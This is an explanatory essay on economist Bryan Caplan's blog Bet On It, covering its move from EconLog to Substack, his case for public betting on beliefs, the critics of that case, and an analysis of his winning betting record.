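# Bet On It: the origins of Bryan Caplan's blog and his case for public betting

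## How Caplan moved from EconLog to Bet On It

Bet On It is the blog of Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. The name comes from his view that people should bet publicly on what they claim to believe. In a public bet, named people publish both the terms and the outcome. Caplan has made such bets for about two decades, on subjects from elections to the end of the world, and a few concern AI.

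Caplan's best-known books are *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, on why democracies choose bad policies; *The Case Against Education*; and *Open Borders*, a non-fiction comic book. He is openly libertarian. He wants governments to radically deregulate immigration, housing and labor markets and to cut spending on education, health care and universal social programs.

### Leaving EconLog

Before Bet On It, Caplan wrote for EconLog, the group blog of Liberty Fund, an American foundation that promotes the study of free societies. He joined in 2005, before he had published a book, and stayed for seventeen years. He was already betting in public there. The index of his EconLog posts, *Bryan Caplan*, includes "Alien Bet", "A Nobel Bet", "Persecution Bet", "I Win My Trump Bet" and "I Win My Climate Shock Bet", all from 2021.

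Caplan announced the move on EconLog on 21 February 2022. His last post there, "Generalizing Huemer", appeared on 28 February, and Bet On It opened on 1 March. The Salem Center for Policy, a research center in the business school of the University of Texas at Austin, hosted the new blog. Caplan had spent about four months of the Covid pandemic at the center as a visiting scholar, and he credited its executive director, the statistician Carlos Carvalho, with making it a home away from home.

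As part of the post, Caplan became editor as well as chief blogger, and agreed to spend several weeks a year in Austin, help recruit other visiting scholars, and hold public events. He kept his professorship at George Mason. In return, he got control of a whole website, and he invited readers to send requests about its look and functions.

Much of the farewell post is about how badly the world had gone since 2005. Caplan thought that younger economists had lost the economic way of thinking, that socialism had become respectable again, and that governments and the public had reacted horribly to Covid. In 2005, he wrote, he would have predicted a two-week shutdown before life roughly returned to normal, a prediction "off by a factor of fifty". (Fifty times two weeks is a little under two years, about the time from March 2020 to the post.) Economic and technological progress, by contrast, had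 gone about as he expected. Marginal Revolution's *Bryan Caplan is starting his own blog*, a notice on the blog of Caplan's George Mason colleague Tyler Cowen, called this growing pessimism the more interesting part of the announcement.

Caplan's colleagues were sorry to see him go. In a tribute on EconLog (2022), one of them credited him with coining the "Ideological Turing Test", a test of whether a person can state an opponent's view so well that listeners think the speaker believes it. Another long-serving EconLog writer, David Henderson, who had once lost a bet on education to Caplan, resigned in August 2025 to concentrate on his own newsletter.

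### From a stand-alone site to Substack

Bet On It began on its own site, betonit.blog, with a custom design and some programming help from Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Caplan for a podcast. The blog is now on Substack, a platform that publishes blogs and emails each new post to subscribers. The archive there goes back to 2005.

Readers who visited the new site in the last week of February 2022 complained on EconLog that it had no RSS feed (the file that lets reading software pick up new posts automatically) and no other way to subscribe. One found about eight sample posts that had probably come with the template. Another got a "server not found" error on 27 February and reported the next day that it was fixed.

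Caplan had considered Substack but did not start Bet On It there. In the blog's *Who Should Switch to Substack?*, written after the switch, he said the main reason was that he had wanted to customize the blog's look. He called this reason "pretty foolish", since Substack thinks hard about design and a writer's own changes could easily make things worse. He kept the banner from the first site and put it at the top of the emails.

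Two people helped change Caplan's mind. In *The Archives Are Open*, Caplan said he switched partly on the advice of David Spearman, a former economics PhD student at George Mason who became the blog's webmaster shortly before the move. The other was the political writer Richard Hanania, who recalled in *Why You Should Be on Substack* that he raised the matter after noticing he had almost stopped reading Caplan's blog, despite being a great fan of the work. He had tried to sign up for Caplan's emails but gave up after hitting a glitch. By Hanania's account, the two had been talking for "a few months", so they started at about the time of the launch or earlier, and the blog he had almost stopped reading was probably EconLog.

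The switch came within about two months of the launch. Hanania wrote that he had "recently" convinced Caplan to move. His essay dates from early April 2022, since it mentions that Substack had released its app the month before, which was March, and that Elon Musk had just become Twitter's largest shareholder, which became public on 4 April. The oldest entry in the books section of Caplan's Substack is dated 2 May 2022. Caplan therefore most likely moved in April, though late March is possible. After the move, a reader commented on Bet On It that a search for the blog's name still brought up the old address first and the Substack fifth.

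Spearman then brought over more than 5,000 EconLog posts. By the autumn of 2026, Reletter's *Bet On It*, an entry in a newsletter directory, listed 6,023 issues, so at most about a thousand had been written since the launch. Most of the posts now on Bet On It therefore come from EconLog, including the posts in which Caplan announced many of the early bets.

It is less clear whether the Salem Center still sponsors the blog. In March 2026, *About the Blog* still described Bet On It as a project of the center. But the same text says Caplan is still working on *Build, Baby, Build*, a book on housing that came out in May 2024, so nobody had revised it for a long time. Caplan's university web page, *Bryan Caplan*, is better evidence. In February 2025, it listed *Build, Baby, Build* among his finished books and still named the Salem Center as the blog's host. However, he may have updated the list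 of books and left the rest of the page alone.

The Salem Center's staff list, *Our People*, includes Caplan as a senior visiting scholar, but it dates from when Carvalho still ran the center. Carvalho has since left to become president of the University of Austin, a new institution separate from the University of Texas, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker biography, *Carlos Carvalho*. The sponsorship probably lasted into early 2025, but it is unclear whether it continued after he left.

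### What the blog is about

Cowen once joked that Caplan was not really a blogger, because he did not react to the news. Caplan thought this fairly described his aim of writing pieces that would last, and he kept that aim at the new site. In the opening post, *Bet On It*, he promised to take up "the meaty questions of social science, philosophy, and life" and warned that he would rarely respond to current events or the latest study.

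Caplan complains that the news media answer the wrong question, even when they answer it correctly. Roughly a thousand people are murdered in the world every day, he wrote, and he saw no reason to be especially outraged by the few murders the media cover. He would rather promote research he thinks people undervalue and point out opportunities they overlook. His examples in the opening post include nuclear power, deregulated housing, and more relaxed parenting, which he favors because he thinks high-effort parenting has little effect on how children turn out.

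The title "Bet On It" refers narrowly to betting itself and broadly to the gap between what people say and what they do. Caplan defended betting on three grounds: bets make vague claims precise, show how far people really disagree, and build up track records. He mentioned that his own record was 23 wins out of 23. The broader meaning covers people whose actions show that they don't mean what they say, such as someone who declares that safety must be the absolute priority and then eats in a restaurant during a pandemic. Caplan's sharpest example is a London homeowner who says that immigrants have ruined the city but doesn't sell their expensive house and move.

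The question is a good one, but staying put shows only that the harm, as the homeowner feels it, is smaller than what they would lose by leaving. They may have a job in London, children in school and friends nearby. Caplan more or less grants this. An owner who said that immigrants had made the city 2% worse could reasonably stay, because people don't move house over 2%. People's behavior is therefore better evidence of exaggeration than of outright falsehood. Exaggeration is Caplan's first target in the post, and he thinks people overstate because measured claims are dull.

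Caplan sees the exaggeration as part of a more general tendency to say what sounds good instead of what is true, which psychologists call Social Desirability Bias. His version is "When the truth sounds bad, people lie." He is not sure that this does much harm between individuals, since white lies make life smoother, but he thinks it does harm in politics. A vote is closer to a word than to an action, because the voter gives up almost nothing by casting it, so politicians can win by promising policies that sound good and work badly. Caplan calls this demagoguery and made opposing it part of the blog's mission.

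It is unclear how much of politics this explains. In the opening post, Caplan asserts without argument that present policies on education, health care and immigration survive because they are easy to sell to the public, but a voter who supports public schools may simply value them more than he does. The idea is also useful outside his own politics. The EconLog tribute describes people who would come up to its outspoken writer after an event, look around furtively and agree in a low voice. The writer had long wondered why, and learned from Caplan's posts that they were afraid of how it would sound.

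Caplan, himself a libertarian, also called "Government always fails" a silly argument and said that he avoids libertarian claims that are emotionally tempting but wrong. He promised to write with a bettor's mentality even when he isn't betting, which for him includes never forgetting base rates. A base rate is how often something has happened in similar past cases, used as a starting estimate for the current one.

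The blog covers AI only occasionally, although its present address ends in ".ai". None of the twelve post titles from 3 December 2025 to 22 January 2026 is about AI. They deal with Caplan's new book *Unbeatable*, a tour of Peru and Bolivia, a debate on poverty, immigration policy, and a diagram that he thinks economics textbooks lack. One of the four posts from 20 to 29 April 2026 concerns AI. In it, Caplan (2026) announced a second bet on whether the world will end by 2030. The other three are a class for high-school economics students, a conversation about culture, and the text of a 2005 debate on religion.

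AI came up again on 28 September 2026 in an essay on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort. In *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism*, the philosopher Walter Veit (2026) quotes Caplan's complaint that many of its members have lost interest in cheap, proven ways of saving lives and "started obsessing about AI risk". AI interests Caplan mainly because he thinks other people worry about it too much, which gives him a reason to bet on it.

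### How a bet states a probability

Someone who says that a candidate "has no chance" might mean one chance in twenty or one in a million. A bet narrows this down through its odds, the ratio of what one side risks to what the other side risks.

Caplan once bet $200 against $1 that Ron Paul, a libertarian-minded congressman from Texas, would not become president of the United States. The odds were 200 to 1. If Paul failed, Caplan would collect $1, and if Paul succeeded, Caplan would pay $200. Let *p* be the probability that Paul becomes president. Caplan then wins $1 with probability 1 − *p* and loses $200 with probability *p*, so his average gain in dollars is

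1 × (1 − *p*) − 200 × *p* = 1 − 201*p*.

This comes to zero when *p* is 1/201, or about 0.5%, the break-even probability at which neither side gains on average. The bet favors Caplan if *p* is lower and the other side if it is higher. The divisor is 201 because it counts all the money at stake, Caplan's $200 and the other side's $1. In general, a person who risks *a* to win *b* by betting against an event breaks even when the event's probability is *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 50% when the stakes are equal.

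If Caplan was betting to make money, he thought Paul's chance was under about 0.5%, though the odds don't show how far under. If the true chance was 0.1%, he stood to gain about 80 cents on average, a small reward for putting up $200.

The other bettor's beliefs are harder to infer, because people will risk a dollar for fun or out of loyalty to a candidate. But for a supporter who sincerely gave Paul a 2% chance, the bet was worth about $3 on average for a $1 stake, and turning it down would have been hard to reconcile with that estimate.

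## The argument for betting on beliefs, and its critics

Caplan thinks badly of people who turn down bets like that one. From childhood through his twenties he believed that only fools bet, but he changed his mind after meeting the economist Robin Hanson, now his colleague at George Mason. In 2016 he called thinkers who won't back their views with money "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards" on Econlib, the Liberty Fund website that hosts EconLog.

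Caplan put the case more carefully on Econlib (2021). He argued that bets make claims clearer, build up a record, and make errors more expensive. But he added that people who refuse to bet at all know, deep down, that they don't know what they are talking about.

### Why a bet might improve a claim

Betting forces two people to say what they mean, because they have to agree on resolution terms, the written conditions that decide who has won. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismissed his own first summary of a disagreement as "vague poetry" before giving the literal terms.

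Bargaining over terms can also reveal a disagreement that nobody had stated. In May 2009, Caplan offered to bet that unemployment in Europe would average at least one percentage point more than in the United States from 2009 to 2018. In *Betting with Bryan Caplan*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2009) called betting "usually unwise" but said he would accept if people in prison counted as unemployed. He estimated that this would add about 1.5 points to the American rate and 0.2 to the European one, so Caplan would have needed a gap of about 2.3 points on the ordinary figures to win. The two men disagreed about what the unemployment rate should measure as well as where it was heading. In other cases, bargaining shows that there is no disagreement. One Econlib reader described how friends who try to write down a bet often find that they had misunderstood each other.

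Caplan calls his theory of why people need this discipline rational irrationality. His chapter on it in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* opens with Descartes's remark that people reason better about matters where a mistake will hurt them badly than scholars do about speculations that have no consequences. *Is Your Rationality on Standby?*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, lists the steps. People reason normally about questions to which they have no emotional attachment. On other questions, they watch for false beliefs that could harm them. They believe whatever feels best if a belief would do them little harm, and become more disciplined if it could do them a lot. Caplan's theory is that people's rationality stays on "standby" until error becomes dangerous, and it doesn't assume that they see the truth and then suppress it.

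One of Caplan's examples is religion. Whether the earth is 6,000 or 6 billion years old makes no difference to daily life, so believers can easily ignore the geological evidence. But many religions promise paradise to martyrs, and he pointed out that hardly any believers are eager to die for it.

A bet makes it costly to be wrong. Someone who enjoys predicting a crash loses nothing when it doesn't happen, unless they have bet on it. If Caplan's theory is right, just considering the bet should improve their thinking, long before anyone knows who has won.

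### Forerunners and allies

Stafforini's *Betting* collects several early arguments for betting on beliefs, including one from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant thought that a bet makes an overconfident speaker hesitate. They may be willing to stake one ducat on their conviction but not ten, and they become very timid if they imagine staking the happiness of their whole life. In a book published in 1648, the physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed a bet to settle a medical dispute. He challenged the established doctors to take 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and other illnesses, divide them by lot, and let each side treat half. The two sides would then count the funerals, with 300 florins at stake.

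The best-known modern example is the Simon-Ehrlich wager. Julian Simon, an optimist about population and natural resources, could not get as much attention as best-selling pessimists such as Paul Ehrlich. In 1980, he challenged Ehrlich to a ten-year bet on the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals. Simon bet that they would fall, Ehrlich took the other side, and Simon won. Hanson later complained that editorial writers dismissed the result and told Simon to bet on something more meaningful, but would not bet themselves.

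A reader of Bet On It pointed out that Simon also refused bets, rejecting fifteen new wagers that Ehrlich and others later proposed. Another reader thought the new terms were much milder than Ehrlich's usual predictions of doom, which may be a good reason to refuse. But if Simon could have good reasons to refuse a bet, the people Caplan calls frauds could have them too.

Hanson proposed making betting an institution rather than just a challenge between two people. In *Could Gambling Save Science*, a conference paper published in a journal in 1995, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed "idea futures", markets in which anyone could bet on how a scientific controversy would turn out. His example was Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Other scientists called it impossible and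 began to take it seriously only in the 1960s. Hanson imagined Wegener offering to risk 1 to win 4, which makes sense only if the theory has at least a 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, chance of being right. Opponents would have had to accept that estimate or bet enough money against it to move the odds.

Simply Statistics' *Prediction Markets for Science* (2015) objected that experiments are the only real way to test a hypothesis, and that most bettors will contribute opinions without having done one. Hanson's paper already contained a reply, which imagines a laboratory that spends $300,000 to measure a particle's mass. The market gives a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain value, and the experiment puts the chance at 0.1% at most. The laboratory bets against the high value, publishes its result, and makes $400,000 as the price falls. This answers the objection for a market big enough to pay for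 research, but not for a personal bet, because winning $100 from Caplan wouldn't cover the cost of such an experiment.

Economists at the Stockholm School of Economics tried a version of Hanson's idea. According to Marginal Revolution's *gambling can save science* (2015), they set up a market where people bet on which psychology papers would fail to replicate. Other researchers were repeating the experiments anyway, so the bettors only had to forecast the results.

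The best-known slogan for betting is the title of *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a Marginal Revolution post by Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist, who writes the blog with Cowen. Before the American election of 2012, the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet with a critic, and the public editor of *The New York Times*, where Silver was blogging, called this inappropriate. Tabarrok replied that a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs an honest person, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He answered the worry that a bet would give Silver a stake in the result by saying that Silver should be willing to take either side at the odds his model implied. The *Times*, he added, could even bet part of Silver's salary, pick the side at random, and wait until after the election to tell him which side it had picked.

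The random choice removes any reason to favor a candidate, but it also removes the penalty for bad odds. If Silver's odds were wrong, one side of the bet would gain on average what the other lost, so choosing his side by coin toss would cost him nothing on average. To penalize bad odds without giving Silver a reason to favor a candidate, a critic would have to choose the side and keep the choice secret from him.

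### The Bettor's Oath

Caplan's *The Bettor's Oath* (Econlib, May 2012) is a pledge inspired by the oath of the Night's Watch in *Game of Thrones*. Its central promise is "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Oath-takers can therefore avoid a bet by making their claim more modest or withdrawing it. They also promise to weigh their words when nobody is there to challenge them, as if other oath-takers were listening.

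They also promise to give a probability whenever someone asks for one, and not to call themselves certain of anything they would not stake their life on, which is close to Kant's test. They will make conditional bets, which are called off if a stated condition isn't met. A reader pointed out that many important opinions are about what would have happened under a policy nobody tried, and conditional bets can't settle these because they are called off when the policy isn't tried.

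In the rest of the oath, bettors promise to state any reservations when they make the bet. If they lose, they will admit defeat, pay promptly and never protest that they were "really right". If they win, they will not shame the loser, who "has far more honor" than people who only talk. Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath was wrong, and a reader asked him for odds of 32 to 1.

### One bet and a long record

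In "What a Bet Shows", on Econlib (2017), Caplan agreed with critics that one win doesn't prove he knows better than they do. A person who offers 1,000 to 1 and loses may only have been foolish to offer such odds. Caplan puts much more weight on a betting record, the count of a person's settled bets, won and lost. He compared a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player can win by luck, and a record to a tennis ranking. He had won all 14 of his settled bets by then, and thought such a record almost certainly shows superior knowledge and judgment.

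The comparison leaves out the odds. Suppose that someone repeatedly risks $1 to win $20 on events that each have a 10% chance. They lose nine bets out of ten, but gain an average of 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = $1.10 per bet. This is excellent betting, and a count of wins would rank it near the bottom. A tennis ranking also measures skill at one game. As a reader of the post remarked, 14 wins on one subject would be more impressive than one win on each of 14 subjects. (Other critics say that Caplan picks easy bets.)

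Caplan wants records because nobody has time to listen to every commentator. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, from July 2013, he said the point was to clearly separate serious thinkers, who measure their words, from frivolous ones, who exaggerate and then claim that events have vindicated them. Cowen had accused the bettors of wanting to see people get their comeuppance. Caplan denied it and cited the promise in his oath not to shame a loser.

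### Cowen's complaint

After losing a bet to Caplan on unemployment, Cowen made his main objection to betting in the Marginal Revolution post *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (February 2016). He wrote that betting locks people into positions and gets them rooting for an outcome. It also turns the end of the bet into a contest of status and puts the winner in a "celebratory mindset", all of which lowers the quality of dialogue and introspection. Cowen admitted that he had relied too much on the unemployment rate, but he thought Caplan had learned the wrong lesson. Caplan took the result to confirm that American labor markets usually recover quickly, although the share of people with jobs had only partly recovered and wages were weak. Cowen felt that he had won because he was the only one admitting mistakes.

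Caplan answered Cowen line by line in Bet On It's *Betting Rules*. He argued that rooting for an outcome is harmless unless the bettor can affect it. He also argued that insight is worth celebrating, and that a bettor's victory lap is far less bad than pundits celebrating endlessly without ever saying in advance what would count as victory. Hanson added on Overcoming Bias that Cowen was comparing bettors with saints. He argued that people who don't bet also root for positions, and that betting at least gives people some reason to be right.

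Hanson's reply answers most of the complaint. The worry about locking people in is harder to judge, and neither side offered evidence. Caplan took locking in to mean that bettors state their positions clearly, but Cowen presumably meant that they become less willing to change their minds. An Econlib reader pointed out that a bettor can buy the bet back at a negotiated price, though that would still be embarrassing.

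The replies don't address Cowen's point about the wrong lesson. Facts and Other Stubborn Things' *The problem with betting on theory* (2013) had raised a similar problem when Caplan urged Keynesians to bet that output rises when government spending does. Governments often spend more because the economy is weak, so output may fall after an increase even if the spending helped. If careful statistical work struggles to separate two theories, a bet on a headline number is unlikely to succeed. Caplan conceded to Cowen that broader questions remained, but said people should be grateful for progress on the narrower one. That is fair, as long as the winner doesn't claim to have settled the broader questions too.

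### Small stakes

Cowen also based an objection on Caplan's own theory that people become more rational as the stakes rise. On Marginal Revolution (2013), he asked why a tiny bet should then show what people really think, and he compared such bets to cheering for a sports team.

Caplan had already answered a similar challenge on Econlib (2010) from a reader who wanted to see bets of $25,000 or more. He replied that if a couple of hundred dollars were nothing to a professor, it would be easy to get professors to bet, but it was "like pulling teeth". He thought bettors also stake their reputation and bragging rights, and that many have spouses who disapprove.

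This means the theory still holds, because a bettor can have a lot to lose even when the sum is small. But it also makes the odds a poor guide to what people believe. A reader of Bet On It imagined someone who gives an event a 20% chance and is offered odds of 4.1 to 1. On a $100 stake, the bettor would gain an average of 0.2 × 410 − 0.8 × 100 = $2, but would have an 80% chance of having to concede in public. Most people would decline. Small public bets therefore work best when one side thinks an event very likely and the other very unlikely.

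*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* summarizes a different objection from the economist Noah Smith, that a bet may be a hedge against some other risk. Smith once arranged bets with two people so that he could not lose, and neither bet showed what he thought. Caplan replied in *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, on Bet On It, that ordinary people don't manage their money this way. He argued that they think about one thing at a time, so the best way to learn what someone believes about inflation is to press them to bet on inflation.

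That seems right for most $100 bets. However, *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?* (Baccelli 2017) showed that the problem goes beyond clever investors. Money may be worth more to a person in one outcome than in another. For example, someone who dreads a candidate's victory might bet on it as a consolation. Baccelli argued that choices alone cannot identify beliefs in such cases.

### Good reasons to refuse

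Risk aversion is a weak excuse for turning down a small bet, since many people who cite it probably own stocks. Bad odds are a better reason. As a reader of Econlib (2013) noted, someone who expected Mitt Romney to win the 2012 election should still have refused an even-money bet, because betting markets offered better odds. Another reason to decline is that the opponent may know something the bettor doesn't. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, pointed out that willingness to bet is itself information.

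The economist Scott Sumner gave the fullest defense of refusing bets like Caplan's on Econlib in December 2024. He wrote that small sums mean little to him, that he feels bad when he wins money from a friend, and that strangers may not pay. If he beat someone famous, hostile readers would bombard him with challenges. He would also want to consult his wife before making a large bet.

Before the 2024 election, Sumner gave Donald Trump a 75% chance of winning when markets gave 60% to 65%. At his odds, a $100 stake on contracts costing 62 cents and paying $1 would have paid out about $121 on average, before fees. He still didn't think this was worth the trouble of opening an account. His other reason for not betting is philosophical, because he thinks business cycles and asset prices are basically unpredictable and that economists should be judged on policy. He doubts that he can forecast big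 swings in total spending, but believes he knows how to prevent them.

Caplan's replies don't answer this objection. A weaker claim still holds, that refusing a bet gives some information. Dourado defended this claim in *Some points on betting* during the 2013 debate. A refusal is more informative when someone who claimed to be nearly certain turns down generous odds and won't soften the claim.

### Unlikely ideas

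Cowen feared that a duty to bet would be a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan first called it a tax on false ideas, then admitted that it also taxes thinking out loud, and finally concluded that it taxes people who think out loud and won't back down when they hear good criticism. Dourado was less sure, because people might repeat conventional views to avoid being asked to bet, and a few wild claims turn out to be true, though most are false. Caplan had counted it as a benefit that the norm would lead frivolous people to silence themselves, but it would also silence some people who were right.

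A critic on Overcoming Bias objected to even-money bets. An idea with a 10% chance of being right can be very valuable, but betting on it at even odds is foolish. The remedy is to bet at long odds, as in Wegener's imaginary offer. But the critic thought two people would rarely agree on the right odds, and most of Caplan's bets are at even money. Adjusting the odds also doesn't help when an idea is so new that nobody can yet write terms for settling a bet on it.

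### Losing with honor

Another reader accused Caplan of "freerolling", a gambler's word for playing with nothing to lose. Caplan gets credit for his judgment if he wins, and even if he loses, by his own oath he has more honor than people who never bet. Other readers of the Econlib post replied that he does have something to lose, because a public bet keeps a bad prediction from being forgotten. He has more to lose in this way than most people because he advertises his record.

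The objection still points to a tension in Caplan's view. He wants losing a bet to be respectable so that more people will bet, but under his theory of rational irrationality, people think carefully because being wrong hurts. Treating losers more gently should therefore give people less reason to think carefully.

### Personal bets and market prices

Cowen's most sweeping argument is that anyone with real foresight should be running a successful hedge fund. Caplan calls this the "nuclear option", and he answered it on Bet On It in *Betting vs. the Nuclear Option*. Suppose he predicts that unemployment will fall to 4% by a certain date. Cowen would tell him to borrow and buy stocks. But investors may already expect 4%, in which case stock prices already reflect it and he can't profit from the prediction. Many other things also move stock prices. A personal bet depends only on the fact in dispute,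 and Caplan can profit from it if he is right and someone disagrees.

This is a good answer to the advice about stocks. But a reader of the Econlib version pointed out that if the market already agrees with Caplan, he has only found someone who knows less than the market. A prediction market on unemployment would avoid the problem with stocks, since its price would depend on the same single fact as the bet, and it would be harder to beat than one person with a strong opinion. Personal bets, however, can cover questions that have no market, and they test a named person who has made a public claim. They show whether Caplan judges better than the people who accept his bets. Another reader suggested that he publish 50 or 100 predictions a year, each with a probability, and score them afterward to find out whether he judges better than everyone else.

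## What Caplan's betting record shows

Caplan does not seem to have taken up that suggestion, but he has published lists of his bets since 2010, and they allow a rougher test of his judgment.

### The count

Brian McDonald, a student at the University of Chicago, compiled the first list, *My Complete Bet Inventory* (2010). It contained ten bets, including a couple that Caplan had forgotten, and only the Ron Paul bet was over. Of the other nine, Caplan worried most about a bet that the government would not get back all the money from its 2008 financial bailout, because he was relying on the government to report on itself. He later counted it as a win.

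By April 2016, the list had grown to 22 bets, and Caplan counted nine wins, no losses and 13 bets pending. He won three more bets on the American election that November and had 14 wins by June 2017. His wins reached 19 in November 2019 and 20 on 1 January 2020. Caplan then put the list online as a "wiki", although a reader pointed out that only Caplan could edit it. Caplan (2020) wrote that he would "almost surely" lose eventually, because he was going to keep betting.

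When Caplan opened Bet On It in March 2022, he gave his record as 23 out of 23, which may be one too few. After his twentieth win, he won bets on Elizabeth Warren, Donald Trump and a book about climate change. In January 2022, Henderson (2022) also conceded a bet that Caplan had thought was still running, which would make 24. Henderson had bet in 2011 that the share of young Americans enrolled in four-year colleges would fall by more than a tenth in ten years, but it rose from 29.6% to 30.4%.

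The last exact figure Caplan has published seems to be 23. In March 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus opened *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), a set of nine questions on which anyone can forecast how his bets will turn out. According to its introduction, he has made more than 20 public bets and lost none. An older question, *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet* (2020), drew 34 forecasters. Their median answer was January 2025, and they gave a one-in-four chance of a date after February 2026.

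Caplan seems to have passed both dates without losing a bet. He didn't mention a loss when he announced a new bet in April 2026, but he didn't give a tally of his results either (Caplan, 2026). He will probably lose a bet with Matthew Barnett on whether AI can pass his exams, since GPT-4 got an A on one of them in 2023.

### How he won four of the bets

In September 2013, when American unemployment was still above 7%, Cowen bet Caplan at 10 to 1 that it would not fall below 5% in the next twenty years. Cowen would owe $10 as soon as it did, and Caplan would owe $1 in 2033 if it never did. Caplan needed only a 1/11, or 9%, chance of winning to break even. He looked at the unemployment figures back to 1948, assumed that the future would resemble the past, and won in less than two and a half years.

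Under the final terms, Caplan and Quiggin bet $100 at even money. Caplan would win if unemployment from 2009 to 2018 averaged at least 1.5 percentage points higher in the fifteen older members of the European Union than in the United States. In his announcement, quoted in *This betting victory brings my record to 19 wins, 0 losses* (2019), Caplan gave averages of 10.3% for Europe and 6.8% for the United States. The European figure covered a slightly different group of countries because the original series was no longer widely available, but Quiggin conceded anyway. The 3.5-point gap also exceeded the 2.3 points Caplan would have needed if the bet had counted prisoners as unemployed.

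Caplan called this a small piece of evidence that strict labor regulation causes unemployment. But in the same post he cited his "demonstrably good judgment" in support of radically deregulating Europe's labor markets. The bet is too weak to support that recommendation, because Europe had a debt crisis during those ten years and the result doesn't separate the effects of the crisis from those of regulation.

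The bet on the European Union was much closer. Mark Steyn, a conservative commentator, had called a prediction of the EU's collapse by 2020 "rather cautious". In 2008, Caplan offered him $100 at even money that no member with more than 10 million people would officially withdraw before 1 January 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did Henderson, who had made no extreme predictions but thought the terms were generous.

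Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016. Steyn declared victory, and several friends told Caplan to concede. He refused, because he had written "officially withdraws" into the terms to cover this kind of delay. Britain left on 31 January 2020, a month after the bet's deadline, so Caplan won. In *I Win My EU Bet* (2020), he admitted that he "clearly got lucky". He had read in psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting that experts blame bad luck when they are barely wrong but claim great skill when they are barely right, and he didn't want to do the same.

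Some readers called the result a draw in spirit. One reader of Bet On It replied that the real dispute was whether the EU was about to collapse, and that losing because one country left would have been the technicality. Both points have some merit, since Caplan was right about Steyn's claim but nearly lost the bet itself.

In the fourth bet, made in 2021, Daniel Reeves put up $500 against Caplan's $250 that reading *Climate Shock*, by Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman, would make Caplan reverse his view on some important question of climate policy. At those odds, Reeves needed a two-in-three chance of winning to break even on average. Caplan read the book and reported in *I Win My Climate Shock Bet* that it had not changed his mind, and Reeves paid. One of Caplan's reasons was that "predictions of disaster are almost always wrong".

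Caplan says he tried to be fair, and he had warned Reeves not to overestimate his open-mindedness. But he was the only possible judge, and he had $750 and a perfect record at stake. Even if he judged honestly, his win is evidence only that he knew how stubborn he was, not that he understands climate policy better than Reeves does.

### Why he wins

In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan (2016) credited his wins to two habits. He takes what forecasters call the outside view, starting from long-run averages and treating the latest news as a distraction. He also looks for people who take exaggerated language literally and hurries to bet against them. His slogan for the two habits is "numeracy and normalcy".

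He was replying to Scott Sumner, who had argued on Econlib (2016) that Caplan simply takes the consensus view, the one a betting market would reflect if it existed. Sumner said Caplan's opponents fall in love with their own theories and forget that they are nothing special. Caplan answered that consensus views on interesting questions are usually "innumerate and paranoid". He added that Sumner's explanation was circular, because it left out how Caplan works out what the market view would be when no market exists.

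Readers have mostly given a simpler explanation, that Caplan bets on the status quo and finds people who will give him even money. In a January 2020 comment on EconLog, Richard Hanania made the related point that Caplan picks his opponents, and that beating the worst predictions on the internet is less impressive than beating a market or a consensus of experts. Hanania allowed that Caplan might just be very good at spotting nonsense.

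*Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment*, a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, came to a similar conclusion in friendlier terms. It compared Caplan to a batter who knows which pitches to swing at and a poker player who waits for an almost unbeatable hand. A commenter gave examples of easy bets. One of Caplan's opponents bet at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican nomination, when many candidates were still running and Trump was the front-runner. Others bet at even odds that the Libertarian candidate Gary Johnson would get 5% of the vote in 2016, and he got a little over 3%.

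These explanations are closer to Caplan's own than they look. Long-run averages usually favor the status quo, and someone who looks for exaggerated claims will end up betting against overconfident people. The disagreement is mostly about how much credit he deserves. Sumner himself thought some of the bets were hard. In 2008, Caplan bet that gasoline would cost no more than $3 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, ten years later. Sumner thought he might have lost without the American shale oil boom. Caplan could also have lost his bet against Hillary Clinton if a few votes in the Midwest had gone the other way.

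The record also leaves out whatever Caplan didn't bet on. In August 2020, after his twenty-first win, Caplan (2020) asked what would confirm his "superior sagacity" if such a streak did not. He then admitted he had not foreseen the pandemic, the global shutdown or the recovery of the stock market. Those misses would have counted against a forecaster who published estimates on a fixed set of questions.

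### What 23 straight wins can show

If every bet had been a coin flip, the chance of winning all 23 would have been about 1 in 8.4 million. Sumner pointed out that among tens of millions of stock investors, some will have amazing records by chance. But very few public intellectuals have made 20 bets and published the results, so luck alone is not a plausible explanation for Caplan's record.

A perfect record is much more likely if the bets were safer than coin flips. If Caplan had a 90% chance of winning each one, his chance of winning all 23 was 0.9²³, or about 9%. At 95%, it was about 31%. Sumner guessed that he himself would have won about 16 of the first 20, or 80%. At that rate, the chance of 23 straight wins is only about 0.6%, so either Caplan was very lucky or his bets were safer than Sumner thought.

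The second is more likely. For a perfect record to have had even a 5% chance, Caplan's average chance of winning each bet must have been at least 88%. Including a few riskier bets makes little difference. With twenty bets at 95% and three at 70% (say gasoline, the EU and Clinton), the chance of winning them all is still about 12%.

These calculations treat the bets as independent, but they weren't entirely independent. Caplan bet against high inflation twice, and also against a recession and against lasting high unemployment. He could win or lose several of these bets together, depending on whether there was a bad economic crisis. A perfect record was therefore probably somewhat more likely than calculated.

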